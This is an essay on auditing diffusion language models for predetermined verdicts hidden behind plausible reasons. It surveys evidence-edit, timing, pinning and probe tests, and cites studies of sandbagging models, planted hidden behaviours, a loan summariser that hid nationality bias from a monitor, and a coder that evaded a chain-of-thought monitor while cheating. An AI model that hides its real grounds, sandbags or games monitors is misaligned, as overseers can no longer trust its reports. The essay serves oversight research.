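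Peng and colleagues knew how their texts had been written. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rate how far each text depended on the known answer. On a five-point scale, Claude gave the default texts an average of 3.6 and the best outline-based texts 2.7. Scores within each group typically varied by about a point, so many of them overlapped. The models that wrote the texts could see the answer in both cases, so the ratings don't show whether a judge could recognise reasoning that came before the answer. A direct test would have one model answer the same questions both reasoning first and answer first, without telling the judge which order was used.

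The wording of the question can greatly affect how well a judge detects unfaithful explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models rate explanations of refused requests. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges hardly separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. An auditor could similarly ask whether paying off the debt would have got the loan approved. A wrong prediction would show that the letter misstates the grounds for refusal, but not when the model decided to refuse.

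Agreement between the reasons and the verdict is a particularly poor sign of honest reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models grade answers to medical and scientific questions, with a written critique either before or after each verdict. Critiques written after the verdict supported it more consistently in seven of eight settings. This is what one would expect if a model that knows the verdict writes reasons to match. Verdict-first grading was also the most accurate in five of the eight settings, so the closer match didn't come at the price of worse verdicts. (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when told to skip the explanation altogether, so the benefit of deciding first may depend on the model and the task.)

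### One letter or a thousand

Weak signs can add up over many texts. Suppose that one-sided reasons appear in 60 per cent of letters whose verdict was planned and 40 per cent of other letters, and that a fifth of a bank's letters have planned verdicts. The probability that a particular one-sided letter had a planned verdict is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.27$$

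The sign has raised the probability from 20 to 27 per cent, which is far too little to justify accusing the bank in that applicant's case. Among 1,000 letters, however, the auditor would expect 440 one-sided ones, compared with 400 if no verdicts were planned. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 30, so the excess would justify a closer look at the model.

This only works if the 40 per cent comes from comparable letters. If the bank's cases were easier than the controls, the model would favour one answer more strongly and write more one-sided letters anyway. A large collection may also contain reversed versions of the same question, and the auditor can check whether their answers contradict each other.

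A single text can show that the model already had its answer only if it contains a slip that reveals this. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the supposed reasoning includes the comment that it "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". A model still working out the answer could not have written that. But a developer can tell the model not to mention the answer, and the next text may contain no such slip.

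## Combining the tests in an audit

An auditor who can do more than read finished texts can check one test against another. Suppose a benefits office uses a diffusion model to screen claims for housing support. For each claim, the model writes a short letter, such as "Your savings of £18,000 are above the limit of £16,000. Decision: refused". A claimant who wants to appeal needs to know whether the savings led to the refusal, and the office needs to know whether the model would have refused whatever the claim contained.

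Researchers have tried most of the tests below, though mainly on mathematics, exam questions and fact-checking. The order of the tests and their use on benefit claims are proposals.

| Access | Test | Question | Result that counts against a planned conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Change the savings, then the claimant's name | Does the verdict depend on the relevant evidence? | The verdict changes with the savings but not the name (this rules out only a predetermined verdict) | Tried on left-to-right models |
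| Output only | Compare many letters with matched controls | Do the reasons lean unusually far towards the verdict? | The letters score like the controls | Weak, and unreliable for a single letter |
| Sampler trace | Time the verdict and the key words of the reason | Which settled first? | The reason settles while both verdicts are still likely | Tried on LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma |
| Sampler control | Pin the opposite verdict and refill the reasons | Does the verdict shape the reasons? | The model gives the same reasons as before | Tried on LLaDA |
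| Sampler control | Pin altered reasons and refill the verdict | Can the reasons change the verdict? | The verdict follows the reasons, and the trace shows that they normally settle first | Tried on LLaDA and DiffusionGemma |
| Activations and weights | Probe for the verdict at the end of the prompt | Is the verdict readable before denoising starts? | The probe does no better than a classifier that sees only the claim's words | Tried on left-to-right models |
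| Activations and weights | Steer towards the other verdict early, then stop | Does the early signal influence the letter? | Steering has no more effect than a random push | Proposal |

The auditor edits claims first because this takes little work and tests for the most serious fault. The auditor lowers the savings from £18,000 to £12,000 and submits each version perhaps 20 times, since the model's output varies between runs. If the refusals continue after the edit, the verdict may be predetermined. But the claim may also fail for a second reason, such as a missing tenancy agreement, so the auditor should choose claims where a single fact decides the outcome.

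A model that passes this test may still have planned its conclusions. To find out, the auditor has to combine the trace with the pinning tests. If the verdict settles before the reasons, and pinning the opposite verdict produces different reasons, the letter probably contains a planned conclusion. The trace will often be inconclusive, because at the rates Asaria and colleagues measured on longer tasks, a 100-token letter would settle in about four to eight calls, and the verdict could easily settle in the same call as its reason.

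The activation tests come last because they need the most access and are the hardest to interpret. Cox and colleagues used a similar order on left-to-right models. They first confirmed that the models usually gave the same answers without written reasoning, then trained probes, and then tried steering.

### Calibrating the tests

Most of these tests produce a score, and the auditor has to decide how high it must be to flag a letter. Setting that threshold requires letters for which the auditor already knows whether the conclusion was planned.

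To create known positives, the auditor can pin "Decision: refused" and let the model fill in the reasons. The verdict then comes first, but it may not have shaped the reasons, since LLaDA often argued for the correct verdict when Devasier pinned the wrong one. The auditor would have to read the letters and remove those that argue against the pinned verdict. Many of the remaining letters would contain invented facts or bad logic, and a detector might learn to recognise those faults instead of the planning. Pinning the verdict that the model would have given anyway should produce examples with fewer of these problems.

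Known negatives can come from claims that the model can't decide without written working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tasks exist for left-to-right models, which have to write down the intermediate results of long calculations. A diffusion model can also carry information between denoising steps in its vectors, so the auditor can't rely on this argument and needs an experiment. A suitable claim might require the average of twelve months' income at changing rates. The auditor fills the space for the working with neutral text and checks that the model fails. The answer should be an amount, because a guess at "approved" or "refused" would be right about half the time.

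Neither set closely resembles a plan that the model forms by itself. A pinned verdict is on the canvas from the start, so a probe trained on these examples may learn only to detect that word. The known negatives are harder than ordinary claims, so a detector could separate the two sets by difficulty alone. In a naturally planned letter, the model might settle on the right verdict after reading the claim and then add sensible reasons.

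Research on lie detection shows that artificial examples can be misleading. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models instructed to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to hide something.

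A language model that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to their own selection, since they had used the chain of thought to check that the models knew they were lying. An auditor who used the sampler trace to confirm known positives would likewise make the timing test look better than it is.

Setting the threshold can also go wrong. Cooney and colleagues reran a probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. After correcting an error in the code that set the threshold, they found that it caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

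Models trained for testing would help with several of these problems. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind call for versions of DiffusionGemma that reason strategically during denoising and hide this reasoning from the final answer. For the benefits office, a developer could train one copy to refuse every claim from a particular district and cite other grounds, and a second copy to follow the rules. The auditor would then have predetermined verdicts that the first copy produced itself, without having to pin any text on the canvas.

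Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), another group at Google DeepMind, doubt that such models provide clear labels for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. The researchers can't tell whether it was strategically hiding its reasons or had only learned a reflex.

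This ambiguity matters less for planned conclusions, whose definition doesn't require intent. Whatever mechanism produced a verdict, an auditor can confirm that it was predetermined by changing the relevant evidence and checking whether the verdict stays the same. But a reflex from narrow training may produce different activations than a plan that emerged during ordinary training, so a probe that works on the test model could fail on the office's model.

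### Audits of models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how well an automated auditor can find something that researchers have hidden. The researchers trained 56 versions of the left-to-right model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

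The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. On the group of models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession. An auditor with full access to the weights therefore shouldn't skip the simpler tests.

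One of the behaviours resembles a predetermined verdict. The model gave only positive feedback to users who seemed to be researchers at Anthropic, and balanced feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the activation tools helped. It did much better when it could make the model write the user's messages. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

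A proposed use of infilling is to try something similar with a diffusion model. An auditor could put the claim form on the canvas, fix "Decision: refused" in place and have the model generate the claimant's details. If the generated claimants often came from one district, the auditor would know to change that detail in real claims.

The success rates in *AuditBench* come from an agent that didn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. The benefits auditor has a specific suspicion, which should make the task easier. However, every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

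*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately hide an ability during a test. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of the five distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without retraining any models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows how easily auditors can mistake odd behaviour for evidence of sandbagging.

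### How often a flag would be right

False alarms matter more when the fault is rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of the office's verdicts are predetermined, and that a test catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 verdicts, the test flags 40 of the 50 predetermined ones and 95 of the other 950. The chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 0.30$$

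Suppose the auditor adds a second test of the same quality and acts only when both tests flag a verdict. If their errors are independent, the second test also flags 80 per cent of the 40 predetermined verdicts that the first test caught, and 10 per cent of the 95 verdicts that the first test wrongly flagged. That leaves 32 correct flags and 9.5 false ones on average, so about 77 per cent are right. However, the auditor now misses 18 predetermined verdicts instead of 10.

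Real tests often make the same mistakes. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give an example from a stool test for bowel cancer. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those were positive again on a second test. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 people would have tested positive twice.

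Using different language models as judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\rho$, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

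All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Correlation has a similar effect on the benefits audit. If each test wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound verdicts, both tests flag a share

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

Replacing $f$ with 0.8 in the same formula gives the share of predetermined verdicts that both tests catch. The table applies the measured correlations to the 1,000 invented verdicts.

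| Correlation between errors | Predetermined, flagged twice | Others, flagged twice | Double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| As among Kohli's judges | 35 | 43 | 45% |
| As in the repeated stool test | 37 | 50 | 43% |
| Complete | 40 | 95 | 30% |

In the benefits audit, easy claims are a likely source of errors shared across tests. If a claimant has £90,000 in savings, the refusal may settle in the first step, pinning different reasons may not change it, and a probe may read it at the end of the prompt. All three results could look suspicious simply because the claim is easy. Changing the savings to £5,000 would probably reverse the verdict, showing that the model had not predetermined it. The auditor therefore learns more by combining a timing test with a change of evidence than by adding a second timing test.

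The auditor can estimate how correlated the two tests' errors are by running both tests on the same calibration cases and counting the cases both get wrong. Counting these separately for easy and hard claims would show whether difficulty causes most of the shared errors.

### Should an early verdict count as a fault?

A rule that flagged every early verdict would flag many correct decisions. One argument for such a rule is that the letter presents its reasons as if they had led to the decision, but early answers are common even in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on difficult benchmarks, about 32 to 67 per cent of left-to-right models' reasoning tokens came after the last change in the predicted answer. Forcing the model to wait might also make its decisions worse, as happened when Devasier delayed LLaDA's verdicts on factual claims.

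Early verdicts also occur in hard cases. Yeom and colleagues found that the share of answer-first responses rose from 36.4 to 92.2 per cent across the difficulty levels of a competition mathematics benchmark, and from 4.5 to 41.1 per cent on school problems as the solutions needed more steps. Answers to harder school problems did settle slightly later, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for when the reasoning settled. An early verdict on a complicated claim is a better reason to investigate than one on a simple claim, because the model is less likely to have worked it out without the written steps.

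How accurate a flag must be also depends on what the office does with it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when rerunning the model takes few resources. A flag that is right 30 per cent of the time is good enough to send a claim to a caseworker, but far too weak to support a finding that the office treated a claimant unfairly.

### What the audit costs

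Saving every probability would take a lot of storage. DiffusionGemma calculates one for each of 262,144 tokens at each of 256 positions, or about 67 million per step. At two bytes each, a letter that takes 12 to 16 steps would need about 1.6 to 2.1 gigabytes. Keeping only the top eight candidates at each position reduces this to fewer than 33,000 tokens and their probabilities, or a few hundred kilobytes, which the office could store for every letter.

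Analysing the traces costs more than storing them. Engels and colleagues warn that giving a monitor the intermediate predictions would make its prompts much longer and more expensive. Pinning tests also add many runs, since testing three altered versions of the reasons and an unaltered control 20 times each takes 80 runs per claim. A practical audit would log every letter, run the pinning tests on a random sample and on flagged claims, and reserve the activation tests for patterns still unexplained. If the model's supplier refuses to provide traces or weights, the auditor can run only the output tests.

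### Training on the signals

A developer who knows which tests the auditor uses may train the model to pass them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of the cheating. One form of retraining raised this to 54.5 per cent, but the monitor then also flagged 20.1 per cent of the honest solutions.

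Korbak and colleagues add that selection can have a similar effect even if nobody trains directly against the monitor. If developers repeatedly use the monitor to find faults and then retrain, they may end up with models whose faults it can't detect.

The timing test is especially easy to spoil. An operator can make every verdict settle last by keeping the verdict position closed until the rest of the letter is finished. This may improve the decisions if the model uses its reasons, but it could also just delay the word "refused" without changing an early preference. To tell which happened, the auditor would have to look at the leading candidates before the position opened and repeat the pinning tests.

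The test that changes the evidence is harder to defeat. If a developer trains the model to change its verdict whenever the relevant facts change, the verdict is no longer predetermined with respect to those facts. The model could still learn to respond only to the changes used in training, so the auditor should keep some claims and edits secret and replace them after each audit.
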